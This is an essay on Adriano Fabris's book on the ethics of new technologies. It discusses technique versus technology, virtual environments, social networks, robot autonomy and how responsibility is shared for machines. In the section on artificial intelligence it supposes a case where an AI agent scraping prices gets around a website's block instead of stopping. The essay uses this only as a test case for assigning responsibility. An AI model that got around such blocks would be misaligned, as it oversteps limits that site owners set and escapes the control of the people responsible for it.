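# Adriano Fabris's "Etica delle nuove tecnologie" and its arguments about technology

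## The book and its distinction between technique and technology

*Etica delle nuove tecnologie* (2012), "Ethics of the New Technologies", is a short book by the Italian philosopher Adriano Fabris on how people should live with phones, networks and self-regulating machines. Fabris has been full professor of moral philosophy at the University of Pisa since 2001. According to the author's note in his *Ethics of Information and Communication Technologies* (2018), he began teaching the philosophy of religions there in 1990, became associate professor of theoretical philosophy in 1998, and directed an institute for religions and theology in Lugano from 2010 to 2014. He has also long worked on communication, and he now teaches the ethics of artificial intelligence at Pisa as well, according to *Perla – Fabris, Insegnare con l'intelligenza artificiale*, Recensionedilibri.it's notice of his 2025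 book on teaching with AI.

The Brescia publisher La Scuola released the book in 2012, at about 150 pages. Scholé, an imprint of Morcelliana, issued a second edition in 2021. *Cosa c'è di nuovo nelle nuove tecnologie dell'informazione e della comunicazione* (Carlo Crosato, 2022) treats that edition as a republication, and its abstract mentions no changes to the text.

The first chapter of *Etica delle nuove tecnologie*, at 34 pages, discusses what technology is. The second and longest, at 58 pages, covers the problems that arise when people interact with phones, virtual environments, social networks and robots. The third sets out an ethics. The publisher's description of the book begins with the suspicion that people may be used by their devices more than they use them.

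The book's full text is not openly available. The published table of contents shows the order of the argument. Maria Benedetta Saponaro's *L'inattualità dell'etica nel cyberspazio* (2017) quotes two passages from the first chapter and summarises part of the third. For many of the steps in between, the best guide is Fabris's later writing, and each later text is dated below because his wording may have changed.

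### From the bone to the robot

The first chapter opens with the confusion between the words *tecnica* and *tecnologia*. In everyday Italian, *tecnologia* has largely replaced *tecnica*, partly in imitation of English, so speakers now use the same word for a chisel and a telephone network. Fabris wants to restore the distinction because he thinks the two words name different things.

Fabris explains technique through the opening of Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which an ape discovers that a bone can serve as a club. The fullest openly available account of this point is in Fabio Fossa's (2019) *Recensione a “Etica per le tecnologie dell’informazione e della comunicazione”*, a review of a later book in which Fabris returns to the scene. In Fossa's account, technique is the imagination and practical knowledge needed to see an object as an instrument, shape it into one, and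 use it to achieve ends that would otherwise be out of reach. The bone does nothing until the ape swings it, and the purpose is always the ape's. The next section of the 2012 chapter is titled "Aristotle's plumber", which probably refers to Aristotle's view that the origin of a crafted thing lies in its maker and not in the thing itself.

Fabris does not see the spacecraft in Kubrick's film as simply a more advanced version of the ape's bone, as the cut from one to the other suggests. In Fossa's summary, technology begins when people organise techniques into a system whose connected parts work towards a single purpose, and these systems tend to develop towards greater efficiency, needing less human intervention or supervision. In 2012 Fabris called this the "emancipation" of technology and traced it through the clock, the factory and the robot. Once wound, a mechanical clock regulates the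 release of its own power and runs without human help. In a factory, workers have to keep up with the pace of the line. A robot takes in information about its surroundings and adjusts what it does next. The 2018 book replaces the robot with the self-driving car and adds that AI systems can learn more efficient ways of working from the data they collect.

Fabris sees the shift from technique to technology as a break, not just a long improvement of tools, because it changes the position of the person. Someone using a hammer acts, and the hammer makes the action stronger, but someone facing a system that is already running has to fit in with it. In *Per un'ecologia degli ambienti digitali*, a 2021 lecture, Fabris says that human action then takes on the character of interaction. He also gives the example of reading. Handwriting and print left readers in charge of the flow of information, whereas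 digital media place them inside a flow with its own logic, which prompts them to respond and turns each response into further data. Asking how to use a tool well is enough for a hammer, but not for these systems. Saponaro quotes a 2016 essay in which Fabris drew the same contrast in terms of responsibility, arguing that technique still has human responsibility at its centre, while machines carry out technological action in processes that are in fact independent of human action, "although in different degrees".

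The factory fits awkwardly into Fabris's series of examples. Fossa identifies it as the Taylorist factory, which Frederick Taylor's followers organised by splitting work into timed operations. Such factories needed thousands of workers, and managers supervised them more closely than workers in most earlier workshops had been. The workers on the line no longer directed the process, but managers still directed much of it. "Independent of human direction" can therefore mean that nobody directs a process, or only that the people caught up in it do not, and Fabris's examples shift between the two meanings.

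### The mirror

The next step, "Alice in the mirror of the machines", is about how living among such systems affects people's picture of themselves. Fabris writes, in a passage Saponaro quotes from page 28, that machines "reveal what we are: tastes, preferences, utopias". They also act as a magnifying lens that changes how people perceive the world and what they can experience.

Fabris (2017), in *Pour une éthique de la mimesis à l’époque des technologies numériques*, explains the mechanism under almost the same heading. Engineers first build machines in the likeness of human beings and make them user-friendly, because friendly machines sell. But the machines are faster and more reliable than their makers, so people start to treat them as the standard and adapt their own conduct to the machines' procedures. Fabris compares this to Lewis Carroll's Alice climbing through the looking glass and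 beginning to act on the other side. He sees the theoretical version of this reversal in transhumanism and posthumanism, which look forward to human beings remade by technology or superseded.

Language encourages this process. People say that machines choose, or have intelligence, because qualifying every verb would be tiresome. In *Etica delle macchine*, a short undated text, Fabris compares the result to the theory of religion of Ludwig Feuerbach, a nineteenth-century German philosopher. Feuerbach held that people project their own best qualities outwards and worship them as God, and Fabris thinks that they now do something similar with machines. Once they have made the machine a rival, they fear that it will dispossess them, or they come to think of themselves as "imperfect automata", a phrase Fabris takes from Descartes. In *La filosofia e lo specchio delle macchine*, Fabris (2018) adds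 that autonomous devices unsettle people's sense of what they are responsible for.

Fabris has stronger evidence for the first direction of the mirror than for the reverse. He cites a 1944 experiment in which the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people attribute human properties and intentions to moving objects. He also admits a limit, which the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori called the "uncanny valley": liking for a humanlike robot rises with the resemblance, then drops sharply when the resemblance becomes too close. For the reverse direction, in which people remodel themselves on machines, he offers transhumanist theory and a general remark about standard procedures, but neither shows how common the remodelling is. The factory, from his earlier list, would have been a better example, since managers there timed workers' movements as if the workers were machine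 parts.

Fabris does not accept that humans and machines are the same sort of thing. In 2017 he objected to cybernetics, the post-war science of control and communication, because it put animals and machines on the same level and tried to explain human behaviour mechanically in order to reproduce and control it. He thinks people, unlike machines, can step back from a rule and judge it, and this difference is why he grants robots only "relative autonomy".

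### From Heidegger to the paradox of control

After discussing the mirror, Fabris turns to Martin Heidegger and the "age of technique". Heidegger argued in his post-war lectures that modern technique is a way of disclosing the world, not just a stock of equipment, and that through it rivers, forests and finally people appear as resources to be used. His German word, *Technik*, covers both technique and technology, which Fabris separates, and by Fabris's definitions this age would be one of technology. In the 2017 article, Fabris uses a related idea of Heidegger's, the "age of the world picture", to describe a time when images refer only to themselves and have replaced what they once represented.

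The section on moral ambiguity covers technology's benefits as well as its harms. Saponaro writes that technologies have improved people's position in the world but also compromise their way of being in it. Fossa's review gives a more practical account, in which digital technologies turn what people do freely and without much structure into a repeatable procedure. Software that corrects a word unasked, for example, saves effort, but it also narrows the act of writing and occasionally produces a blunder. Fabris regards this ambiguity as built into people's relation to technology, so he denies that technologies are morally neutral. He discusses the values they bring with them, their "implicit ethics", in the third chapter.

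Fabris then asks what is really new in the "new technologies". The answer in the short text on machine ethics is the growing autonomy of the devices. On this view, technologies are not new in this sense just because they are digital or recently invented. Even a clock has some autonomy, though far less than a robot.

Fabris gives a section to the dependence of scientific research on technology, the reverse of the common view that technology is applied science. One obvious reading is that a laboratory can study only what its instruments can register. But the second passage that Saponaro quotes, from page 37 in this section, goes much further. In it, Fabris writes that technology sets to work "an overall project of the world" that soon becomes the model for every relation people have with things and with one another. This is Heidegger's idea again, now applied to systems that run by themselves.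 The claim is too strong to hold for every relation, and the surviving quotation contains no argument for it. Fabris can criticise the model in his third chapter only if some relations have stayed free of it.

Fabris also discusses "artificial nature." In the 2021 lecture he says that human beings have always used the tools of technique to make their world artificial, and that the result is culture. The view comes from Arnold Gehlen, a German philosopher who studied how human beings compensate for their natural weakness. Artificiality is therefore neither new nor regrettable in itself, although Fabris adds that the lost balance between culture and the biosphere is now having irreversible effects on the planet. The older artificial world was made by hand, and technology adds parts that act. Devices in a network exchange data whether or not anyone attends to them, and in doing so they help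 to make the environment people live in.

The chapter ends with the paradox of control. People developed techniques to predict and master an unpredictable nature. To master it better, they built systems that need less and less supervision, and those systems now behave unpredictably themselves. The 2021 lecture describes a human powerlessness that grows with the power of technology, and the slides for another Fabris talk, *Problemi etici nell'uso delle ICTs*, pair a greater capacity to act with less control over processes. In *Ripensare l'agente morale*, Fabris (2022) draws the strongest conclusion, that human beings cannot regain control over artificial agents and that no code or declaration has been able to stop the development of a technical possibility once people have realised it.

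That last generalisation is false as it stands. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and industry largely stopped making them. The paradox is sounder, but it depends on what one means by control. A person who hands a task to a machine gives up control of the steps, usually to gain control of the result. That exchange is not paradoxical as long as the machine produces the intended result. It becomes a problem when the machine produces results nobody asked for and nobody can follow the steps well enough to correct them. How often this happens depends on the machine.

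### Testing the distinction

Vincenzo Paglia (2021), the archbishop who then headed the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, uses the two Italian words differently from Fabris. In *Tecnologie digitali ed etica*, he models the pair on "psyche" and "psychology". *Tecnica* is the real phenomenon, including tools and processes, and *tecnologia* is the knowledge of it. He keeps the plural, *tecnologie*, for the particular artefacts that this knowledge makes possible. In this vocabulary, a hammer and a robot both belong to technique, and robotics is a technology in the sense in which psychology is a science.

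Paglia says that he is following current usage, and the ending *-logia* supports his definition. It does not refute Fabris's, because Paglia separates artefacts from knowledge, while Fabris distinguishes between kinds of artefact. But it does show that Fabris is stipulating a meaning, so he has to justify the distinction by its usefulness. Paglia comes very close to Fabris's conclusion without needing his terms when he writes, a few pages later, that digital devices are much more than instruments because they shape the world and people's consciences.

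Fabris (2021), in *Ethics and ICTs beyond Analytic and Continental Philosophy*, calls the difference between technique and technology "categorical", but his definitions are less firm and use words of degree. Fabris and Neri (2018), in *Basic Concepts*, describe technology as a field of acts "largely independent from human actions", and in 2017 Fabris allowed that a hammer has no autonomy "or, at least, limited" autonomy.

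A thermostat illustrates the difficulty. In older models, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools, closing a circuit that starts the boiler. When the room warms up, the strip bends back and the boiler stops. In the 2017 article, Fabris defined a machine as an artificial device that acts with some autonomy because it links a set of tools into a system. The thermostat and its boiler fit that definition well, and they also respond to their surroundings. Yet the householder chose the temperature, and the device only extends that person's power to keep a room warm, which is what Fabris means by technique.

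Fabris could distinguish technique from technology in kind by asking whether the next operation has to wait for a person. It does with a hammer or a bicycle, but not with a clock or a thermostat. Having coordinated parts is not enough, because a bicycle has them and still stops when the rider stops. Responding to the surroundings can't be required either, because a mechanical clock, Fabris's first example of technology, runs the same way whatever happens in the room. But the test of whether an operation waits for a person also counts the snare as technology, since it closes on the animal after the hunter has gone home. People set snares long before anyone built a clock, so the distinction doesn't fit Fabris's history of emancipation. It also doesn't match his worry, since neither snares nor thermostats make people doubt who is using whom. That worry grows with the range of things a system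 can do unsupervised and with how hard it is to correct, both of which are matters of degree.

The passage on page 37 suggests one good reply for Fabris. Whether an object counts as technology may depend on the whole arrangement in which it works, not on what kind of object it is. Some electricity companies now adjust their customers' thermostats remotely when demand is high. The householder still turns the dial, but a system with purposes of its own also affects the temperature and manages the householder as one of its parts. On this reading, the same model of thermostat can be technique in one house and technology in the house next door. This distinction is more useful than one between tools and machines, though it gives up the tidy sequence from bone to robot and leaves many mixed cases to judge one at a time.

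## How people interact with the internet and with robots

The second chapter of *Etica delle nuove tecnologie* opens with the mobile phone, which is a tool when its owner calls a friend but also exchanges data with a network while it lies in a pocket. In the slides for a 2021 talk, Fabris distinguishes three features of such devices: people use them to communicate, they work by transmitting data, and they open virtual environments, which is why he calls them "keymasters". Only the first feature fits the ordinary idea of a tool.

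The chapter first covers the ethics of the phone, then the relation between general ethics and "special" ethics, and then attachment to devices, in a section called "I married a laptop". In his 2021 lecture, Fabris distinguishes between etiquette, the duties of a profession, and principles for anyone who deals with technology. A rule against phone calls in a theatre is a matter of etiquette and does not address how living with a phone affects its owner. On attachment to devices, Fabris cites a 2018 survey by the advertising agency J. Walter Thompson, in which 37% of respondents said they would like a romance with the voice assistants Cortana, Alexa or Siri. Survey answers are weak evidence of how people treat these assistants in practice.

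### What "virtual" means

People use the phrase "virtual reality" for something with real power over their daily lives, though it sounds like a contradiction. In *Los sentidos de lo virtual*, Fabris (2009) starts from older philosophical concepts, and thinks earlier writers were wrong to define the virtual through its opposite, such as the concrete or the actual. Scholastic philosophers held that a possible thing lacks only existence, which something has to add to it. For Aristotle, a potential is a thing's capacity to become something else while remaining itself, as an acorn can become an oak. Thomas Aquinas's word *virtualis* comes from *virtus*, a thing's active power, and so suggests a potential that can realise itself.

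In Aristotle's scheme, a potential is used up when it becomes actual, since an acorn that has grown into an oak can no longer become one. Fabris thinks that in the virtual, possibilities remain open after they are realised. A user of Second Life, an online world where people act through invented characters, can be a knight one day and a shopkeeper the next without giving up either role.

Fabris argues that this leads to indifference in two senses. The options no longer differ in any way that matters, and the person stops caring which one to take. A real choice, he writes, has the "hard taste of renunciation", because choosing one option means giving up another. Online, users either go along with whatever the network proposes or drift from site to site out of curiosity. Fabris also thinks the virtual tends to fuse everything it contains, which abolishes relations, since a relation needs two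 different parties.

This account fits games and browsing much better than the rest of the internet. Someone who has sent money to a fraudster, or an intimate photograph to a stranger, cannot take it back. Fabris acknowledges that chats in which people swap identities can have consequences offline. His argument works best as a claim that online acts seem reversible and inconsequential to the person who performs them, even when they are neither. Researchers could test this by checking whether people act more carelessly when a program hides the consequences. Fabris offers no such test and relies on conceptual analysis.

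### Being able to leave

Libreria Coletti's *Etica del virtuale*, a bookseller's notice of a volume Fabris edited in 2007, lists the practical questions of the time, such as how to behave in a chat or as an avatar in Second Life. These questions belong to what Fabris calls ethics *in* the virtual, which covers rules of conduct within an online environment that is itself accepted, as in codes of behaviour for internet users. Ethics *of* the virtual is the evaluation of that environment as a whole, including how much of one's life to spend there. In a game, for example, a rule against insulting other players belongs to the first kind of ethics, while whether a child should play for six hours a day is a question for the second.

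Fabris thinks that rules for the internet depend on a point of view outside it. National laws had little effect on a network that crossed borders, so self-regulation looked like the only option, but he thought it was plainly failing. It was also circular, because the network had absorbed the standards that were supposed to regulate it. A user who never leaves the network has no standard except what the system allows, while one who also has an everyday life offline can compare the two. This is why Fabris describes reality as the limit of the virtual.

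Fabris himself raises the objection that everyday reality may no longer be solid enough to limit anything if, as the French theorist Guy Debord argued, modern society has turned it into a spectacle. In a 2007 passage that Saponaro quotes, Fabris concedes much of this. He says people have used technical means to make reality thin and spectacular, then lost control of it, and it now constrains what they think and do. In 2009 he replies that a relation *with* the virtual is still different from relations *within* it, and that only people who keep the two apart can fully enjoy what a Second Life offers. He also rejects shutting out the virtual as a danger, because exclusion destroys a relation just as fusion does.

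The reply explains why people should want to keep the distinction, but it does not show that they still can. Second Life was a place people logged into and out of. Many people now bank, work and deal with their children's school through a phone, so they would give up far more by leaving altogether than by quitting a game. In an essay for the Brazilian journal *Revista Signos*, Fabris himself describes a spreading confusion between online and offline, and proposes education as the remedy. In *Ética y robótica*, Fabris, Bartolommei and Datteri (2008) describe a more modest version of leaving. They grant that nobody can steer the technological system as a whole, but say people can still act locally by using or refusing particular devices.

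### Social networks

In *Etica dei social network*, Fabris (2019) applies these ideas to platforms that people use under their own names, where the question of identity is more serious than in Second Life. Users present themselves in a profile, then keep building that identity through what they post and how others respond. This identity is fluid and needs constant confirmation. Fabris uses this to explain why cyberbullying and attacks on a reputation do so much harm, especially to the young, because the damage reaches the identity they are still forming offline.

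Fabris argues that the internet also changes communities. Because anyone with an account can speak, he says, users come to believe that access entitles them to an opinion on anything, whatever they know about it. Since everyone has the same opportunity to speak, everyone is treated as equally competent, and true and false news circulate side by side. He also distinguishes sharing from participating. Participants in a democratic decision compare opinions, give reasons and choose the view they judge best, whereas sharing often means just pressing "like". He thinks democracy weakens if people mistake sharing for participating.

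Fabris calls Twitter hierarchical because, he says, followers could answer the sender but not contact one another. In fact, they could always reply to each other's public posts. He also overlooks a benefit of levelling, which lets a witness with no credentials contradict an official who is lying. Neither point undermines his distinction between sharing and participating, because it depends on whether people give reasons, not on who may speak.

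Fabris considers two remedies. The first is regulation. Companies write their platforms' rules largely to obtain data, and users scroll to the end and click "I agree", partly because they can only accept or refuse the terms. He would like a global authority to set limits, and in 2019 he thought European efforts were still far from effective. In 2022 the European Union passed the Digital Services Act, which gave it stronger powers, including the power to impose large fines.

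The second remedy is prudence, which ancient philosophers regarded as a virtue that people could learn. A prudent user weighs what a platform offers against the loss of privacy and of control over what they post, and keeps something back. Fabris bases this on his account of relations, in which people can relate to one another only if they remain different, and those who expose everything end up with nothing to say. This is sensible advice for a teacher to give, but when users can't negotiate the terms, prudence mostly limits how much they post and has little effect on what the company does with the data.

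### What a robot does not choose

The second half of the chapter turns from environments to machines that act, beginning with the autonomy of robots. Fabris states his view most fully in his 2016 essay "Etica delle macchine", which Saponaro quotes at length. He bases it on a distinction between two similar Italian verbs. A machine can adjust its processes as it goes along (*auto-regolare*), but it cannot give itself the regulations they follow (*auto-regolamentare*).

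For Fabris, people who act in the full sense also know that they are acting, and by reflecting on themselves in this way they discover and strengthen their motives. A machine has a kind of self-determination too, since it follows a procedure, anticipates possible scenarios and responds to them. But it does not choose the criteria and principles by which it deals with its surroundings, other machines and people. The 2021 slides summarize this as the difference between following a procedure and choosing to follow it. The machine's autonomy is therefore "relative", depending on the particular context, the options that someone could anticipate, how designers prepared the responses, and the rules available in each case.

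When a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road, its sensors detect the bicycle, its software predicts where the cyclist will be in two seconds, and the car slows down or pulls out. If the cyclist wobbles, the car corrects its course. This is real self-regulation, because nobody intervenes. But the car's makers and the traffic law, not the car, determined how much room a cyclist ought to have and how much delay to the passenger is worth a smaller risk to a stranger. A human driver follows the same law but can also question it, for instance by crossing a solid line to let an ambulance through and answering for that afterwards, or by deciding not to drive that evening.

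One difficulty is that engineers do not always write such rules. They may instead train the software on recordings of human driving, so that the distance it keeps from cyclists emerges from the data. Fossa (2020) replies in *Etica funzionale*, in support of Fabris, that a learning system extracts a statistical regularity, which counts as a value only if people endorse it. If a system trained to advise on mortgages turned out to discriminate by skin colour, people would check the data rather than conclude that the rule against discrimination was mistaken. Fossa concludes that human beings have a direct relation to values, while machines only pass on values that people have given them.

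The mortgage example shows who has the authority to correct the system, but not that a machine could never revise its own principles. People also receive most of their values from others, and they revise some of them in light of the rest. If a machine changed its rules by applying a higher rule, Fabris would have to explain why human reflection is more than that. His answer is that the person who acts is self-aware, but the passages Saponaro quotes give no way to tell whether a given system is.

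Fossa relies less on self-awareness, because he thinks terms such as consciousness and free will are too disputed to settle the matter. He looks at someone carrying out an order. A soldier who obeys could have refused, so he remains answerable for obeying, and he is pretending if he claims to have been a mere instrument. Fossa argues that a machine really does act on values set by others, without having chosen to.

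The philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini draws a similar boundary in a 2020 book that shares its title with Fabris's essay. Fossa (2020) reports in *Recensione a "Etica delle macchine"* that Tamburrini grants machines "operational autonomy", the ability to carry out a task regularly without human intervention along the way. Tamburrini considers praising or blaming present machines a category mistake, so the ethics of such machines concerns only what people do with them. The question is then which tasks people may hand over, and what control they must keep, when someone's safety or rights are at stake.

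Tamburrini's concept of autonomy is more useful to a regulator than Fabris's. A parking aid and a driverless taxi are both relatively autonomous under Fabris's definition, because neither chooses its principles. Schiaffonati, in *Lettura critica di G. Tamburrini, Etica delle macchine*, explains that the usual levels of vehicle autonomy divide driving into simpler tasks and assign each to the human or the machine. Tamburrini also considers where the machine performs these tasks, since driving in a reserved lane is very different from driving in a city centre. Fabris's definition is meant to explain why a car does not become a moral subject at any of these levels.

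### Robots as moral subjects

Engineers have practical reasons for wanting robots to behave as if they were moral subjects. A self-driving car has to act too fast for a person to take over whenever a decision affects someone's safety, and constant human intervention would cancel the advantage of automation. Fossa (2020), in *Robot morali?*, concludes that designers need to build some analogue of moral judgement into the machine. Such robots only reflect the convictions of the people who program them.

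In *Etica funzionale*, Fossa uses a classification by the philosopher James Moor to show how far machines can be moral agents. An implicit ethical agent has moral limits fixed in its design, like a car that cannot exceed the speed limit. An explicit ethical agent compares scenarios against values and can report how it reached its result. A full moral agent also justifies its decisions in the ordinary human sense. Fossa separates full agents from the other two because only full agents decide what the values should be, whereas many researchers place all three on a single scale.

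Human ethics and roboethics (the translated heading of another section of the 2012 chapter) are harder to separate. Fabris and colleagues describe roboethics as a branch of applied ethics that also asks whether robots deserve moral consideration. People might owe duties directly to robots, which would then have rights, or robots might matter only indirectly, through people's duties to themselves and one another. The 2008 text leaves this open. It even allows that a learning robot might develop its own morality by trial and error, though its builders would still be indirectly responsible for it.

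By 2021 Fabris was saying that an ethics of machine action cannot simply extend human ethics, because the apparatus acts with some autonomy. This is hard to reconcile with his 2016 argument that people choose all the principles. If they do, judging a machine's action seems to amount to judging what people have made, as Tamburrini says. Fabris can answer that the traditional theories judge an action by the nature or virtues of a human agent, and so are of little use for judging a process in which people and machines both act. His ethics of relation, in the third chapter, is meant to cover such processes.

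Fabris can do this without making the robot a person. The 2021 slides mention "electronic personhood", a legal status that Mady Delvaux, then a member of the European Parliament, wanted the European Union to consider for the most advanced robots. Fabris ends the talk by advising people to treat machines as machines and human beings as human beings. His 2016 argument implies that punishing a robot would not punish the people who chose its rules.

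### Who answers for the machine

Fabris and colleagues begin with two senses of responsibility. An agent may be responsible *for* an event it caused, or *to* the principles that guide its conduct. A robot can easily cause an event, but if it does not choose its principles, it cannot be responsible to them, so the second kind of responsibility stays with people.

The builder and programmer of an ordinary machine are directly responsible for it, and the user shares responsibility indirectly by agreeing to use something others made. Learning robots complicate this because humans have less control over them and relate to them as companions rather than as masters to slaves. The builder and programmer are still directly responsible for the conditions in which the robot works, and partly responsible for the environment in which it learns. They are only indirectly responsible for its "choices", because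 these always take place within the hardware and software they prepared.

If the self-driving car hits the cyclist because its braking software contains an error, the programmers are directly responsible. If the car hits the cyclist because it has learned to pass too close, they are directly responsible for how they trained it and indirectly responsible for the manoeuvre. The owner who sent the car out is indirectly responsible in both cases. The 2008 text does not explain how large each share of responsibility should be, which a court would need to know.

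The user's share of responsibility also has a weak basis. Fabris and colleagues compare it to accepting the conditions of free software, but in 2019 Fabris admitted that people rarely read such conditions and cannot negotiate them. A better basis would be what the user knows and can still influence. An owner who ignores a recall notice deserves more blame than a passenger who has hailed a driverless taxi. This fits Fabris's aim in his 2018 essay on the mirror, which was to extend responsibility beyond what people fully control, and dog owners already bear responsibility of that kind.

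### When the device joins the body

After discussing people and machines as separate parties, Fabris and colleagues consider "hybrid" entities that combine organic and artificial parts. They distinguish artificial replacements for familiar human functions from devices that strengthen existing faculties or create new ones. They ask which of these changes are permissible, whether for therapy or enhancement, but give no general answer. They also argue that using a machine changes people even when it stays outside the body, again using the mobile phone as their example.

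Fabris calls the two arrangements interaction and integration. The difference affects both of his main arguments. People who interact with a device can put it down and judge it from a distance, but someone with a pacemaker cannot. Integration also makes responsibility harder to divide. Some insulin pumps measure a patient's blood sugar and adjust the dose themselves. If the patient faints at the wheel after a wrong dose, the failure lies partly in the device and partly in the body it was regulating, and the patient may have had no chance to notice. Fabris's distinction between direct and indirect responsibility still applies to the manufacturer, but it helps much less with the patient, who might become seriously ill by refusing the device.

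### From robots to artificial intelligence

Two books from 2025 apply these questions to AI. One is Fabris and Perla's *Insegnare con l'intelligenza artificiale*, which is about teaching. In his three chapters, Fabris places AI between working alongside people and replacing them, and discusses its challenges under the headings of similarity and identity, space and time, and relations and community. Similarity and identity matter most for the argument about robots, since a system may closely resemble a human being without being the same kind of agent. His last chapter moves from ethics and professional codes to education for digital citizenship, which brings the prudence he recommended for social networks into the school curriculum.

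The other book is a set of dialogues with the computer scientist Vincenzo Ambriola. According to the Pirelli Foundation's notice of the book, *Artificial intelligence, ethics alongside technology*, it covers the ethics of AI, the worlds that artificial entities create through language, and the ecology of digital environments. The second part includes a conversation with an artificial entity. In their conclusions, Ambriola and Fabris call for designers to follow principles such as transparency and respect for inviolable rules, and for a system's training to be separated from its operation to clarify who is accountable. This separation would make the 2008 division of responsibility easier to apply, because investigators could ask whether a failure came from the training or from later use. It would work less well for a system that keeps learning after its release.

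Fabris's argument can be tested on a case he does not discuss. Suppose a company trains an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and asks it to collect prices from a website. The site blocks the agent, which gets around the block instead of stopping. The agent need not have chosen its own principles to do this, since its training could have led it to put finishing a task above respecting a limit. To that extent the 2016 argument holds, and responsibility stays with the company. But Fabris also tied a machine's autonomy to options that people could anticipate and responses they had prepared. Here the developers might have neither foreseen nor intended the agent's response, even if the agent did not choose its principles.

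## The ethics the book proposes

The third chapter of *Etica delle nuove tecnologie* examines the "implicit ethics" of technologies, meaning the values they carry unstated, and then proposes an ethics to set against those values. This idea applies to an AI agent that gets around a website's block to finish its task, because the agent is acting on a ranking of values even if nobody wrote the ranking down. Saponaro, who draws on the chapter, describes two ways technology escapes moral judgement. People may assume that technical progress is good in itself, which leaves ethics nothing to examine, or come to think that whatever is technically possible ought to happen.

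### Values built into technology

Saponaro finds three implicit values in the chapter. The first is function: a device exists to achieve a purpose, and people who live among devices come to value things only for their usefulness. For example, a phone that is short of storage may prompt its owner to delete videos that nobody has opened for a year. Deleting them would free up space, but one of them may be the only recording of a grandparent's voice.

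The system also takes priority over the individual, because what matters is that the whole runs well. For example, an automated telephone menu keeps a company's average waiting time short by making callers sort themselves into categories. If a caller's problem fits none of the categories, the caller hears the options again, but this hardly affects the average.

Finally, technology makes the world seem like a set of causal processes that we can control. Saponaro reports that this control is an illusion, and that the view reduces reality to what necessary causes can explain. For example, parents who track a teenager's phone may start to treat a late arrival as a malfunction with a cause to find, even though the teenager decided to stay out.

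None of these values began with digital technology. Government offices put the smooth handling of files ahead of the people they served long before they had computers. Some of the trouble also lies in design, since a company can add an option to speak to a human being. In Saponaro's summary, the three values seem to belong to technology itself, whereas Fabris, in his 2021 lecture, traces the principles "embedded" in devices to the way people designed and built them. The two views are partly compatible. Designers can choose what a device is for and whom it serves, but every device must have some purpose, so some pull towards usefulness will remain.

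### Laws, codes and committees

The chapter's longest section covers laws, professional codes and ethics committees, the usual public responses to technology. According to the publisher's description of *Etica delle nuove tecnologie*, Fabris wants to show that only a prior ethical inquiry can make these measures truly effective.

Fabris's later texts explain what he thinks professional codes lack. In a German article on the ethics of communication, he says that ethics has to justify principles and also motivate people to act on them. According to Fossa's account of the 2018 book, a professional code gives colleagues shared guidelines, but it does not defend its values systematically or give anyone a reason to care about them.

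Suppose a care home wants to put cameras in residents' rooms to detect falls. The law requires consent, the nurses' code requires respect for dignity, and a committee has to apply both. None of this settles whether an hour of solitude is worth a greater risk of lying injured on the floor. The committee members have to think about what solitude is worth to an old person. Fabris wants this inquiry to come first.

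The demand that ethics motivate people is more unusual. In *Risposte ai miei critici*, a reply to critics of a later book, Fabris (2021) argues that people who merely obey a duty will sooner or later want to be free of it. Purely rational arguments motivate people little better, because they compete with desires and emotions. He thinks principles guide people only when they are already engaged with the others whom the principles concern, which he calls "involvement" (*coinvolgimento*).

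Seat-belt laws count against the claim about effectiveness. Many drivers first buckled up to avoid a fine and kept doing it from habit, without inquiring into the value of life. Ethical inquiry is harder to do without when legislators are deciding what a law should protect, or when a new device falls outside the cases they imagined.

Fabris (2022), in *Ripensare l'agente morale*, also criticises the guidelines for trustworthy AI that an expert group wrote for the European Union in 2019. The group based the guidelines on fundamental rights, so it did begin from principles. But Fabris objects that the guidelines try to regulate artificial agents from the standpoint of human needs and limits, a standpoint he thinks the agents' growing autonomy has made obsolete. He therefore considers a prior inquiry insufficient if it keeps the human being at the centre.

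### The bomb and the permanence of life

Fabris then turns to the atomic bomb and pairs the German physicist Werner Heisenberg with the German philosopher Günther Anders. He probably has in mind a conversation that Heisenberg recalled in his memoirs. In August 1945, Heisenberg and his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker were prisoners in England when they heard about Hiroshima. They distinguished the discoverer, who usually cannot foresee how others will use a discovery, from the inventor, who works towards a definite purpose. On this view, Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission, was not to blame for the bomb.

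Anders drew the boundary of responsibility much more widely. He argued that people can now produce effects far larger than they can imagine or feel, especially when each does only a small part of the work. He corresponded with Claude Eatherly, the American pilot who had reported clear weather over Hiroshima and later suffered from guilt, and admired him for not using his small part as an excuse. De Tuglie, in *Günther Anders e la sfida tecnocratica al Prometeo del XX secolo*, describes Anders's call for the courage to be afraid, so that people might recover their freedom and delay the "Time of the End".

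Fabris moves from the bomb to Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who made responsibility for the future the centre of ethics. *Sulla possibilità del futuro* explains that Jonas thought earlier moral rules assumed people who were alive at the same time and shared the same conditions. Nuclear waste breaks that assumption because it can harm people born thousands of years from now. Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative, that the effects of an action must be compatible with the permanence of genuine human life on Earth. Fabris uses the phrase "permanence of life on Earth" in his heading. Crosato later proposed extending the book's arguments with an ethics between generations.

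These thinkers help Fabris extend responsibility beyond what people intend and beyond the present. But the bomb is an odd model for phones and networks. Someone has to order its use, and everybody notices when that happens. A network works through millions of small exchanges that most users want, so the fear Anders thought people needed more of is a poor guide to it. Jonas also kept human life at the centre of his imperative. Fabris can extend responsibility as far as Jonas did, but by 2022 he could no longer accept its human-centred basis.

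### Standing in for the machine

Fabris's own proposal in the chapter is to act in relation with technologies and then take responsibility for them. These two steps lead to a conclusion that starts from Franz Kafka.

In his short text on machine ethics, Fabris says that people need to understand both the affinities that make a relation with machines possible and the differences that any relation requires. A tenant who uses a translation program to write to a foreign landlord can rely on an affinity, since the program produces sentences that the landlord will understand. The difference is that the program is not responsible for what it writes. If the translation includes a promise to pay by Friday, the tenant has made that promise and should check the wording.

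In Fossa's account of the 2018 book, people are responsible for the relations they begin and for the environment that makes those relations possible, even when they do not directly control it. In 2022 Fabris called this an *etica della supplenza*, an ethics of standing in, in which human beings take on responsibility for machines, as they do for everything in nature that cannot take it on itself.

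*Supplenza* is also the ordinary Italian word for a substitute teacher's job. A substitute takes charge of a class she did not choose, and she is responsible for what happens next even though she is not to blame for the state in which she finds it. In the same way, a person can take responsibility for a technology without being guilty of its faults.

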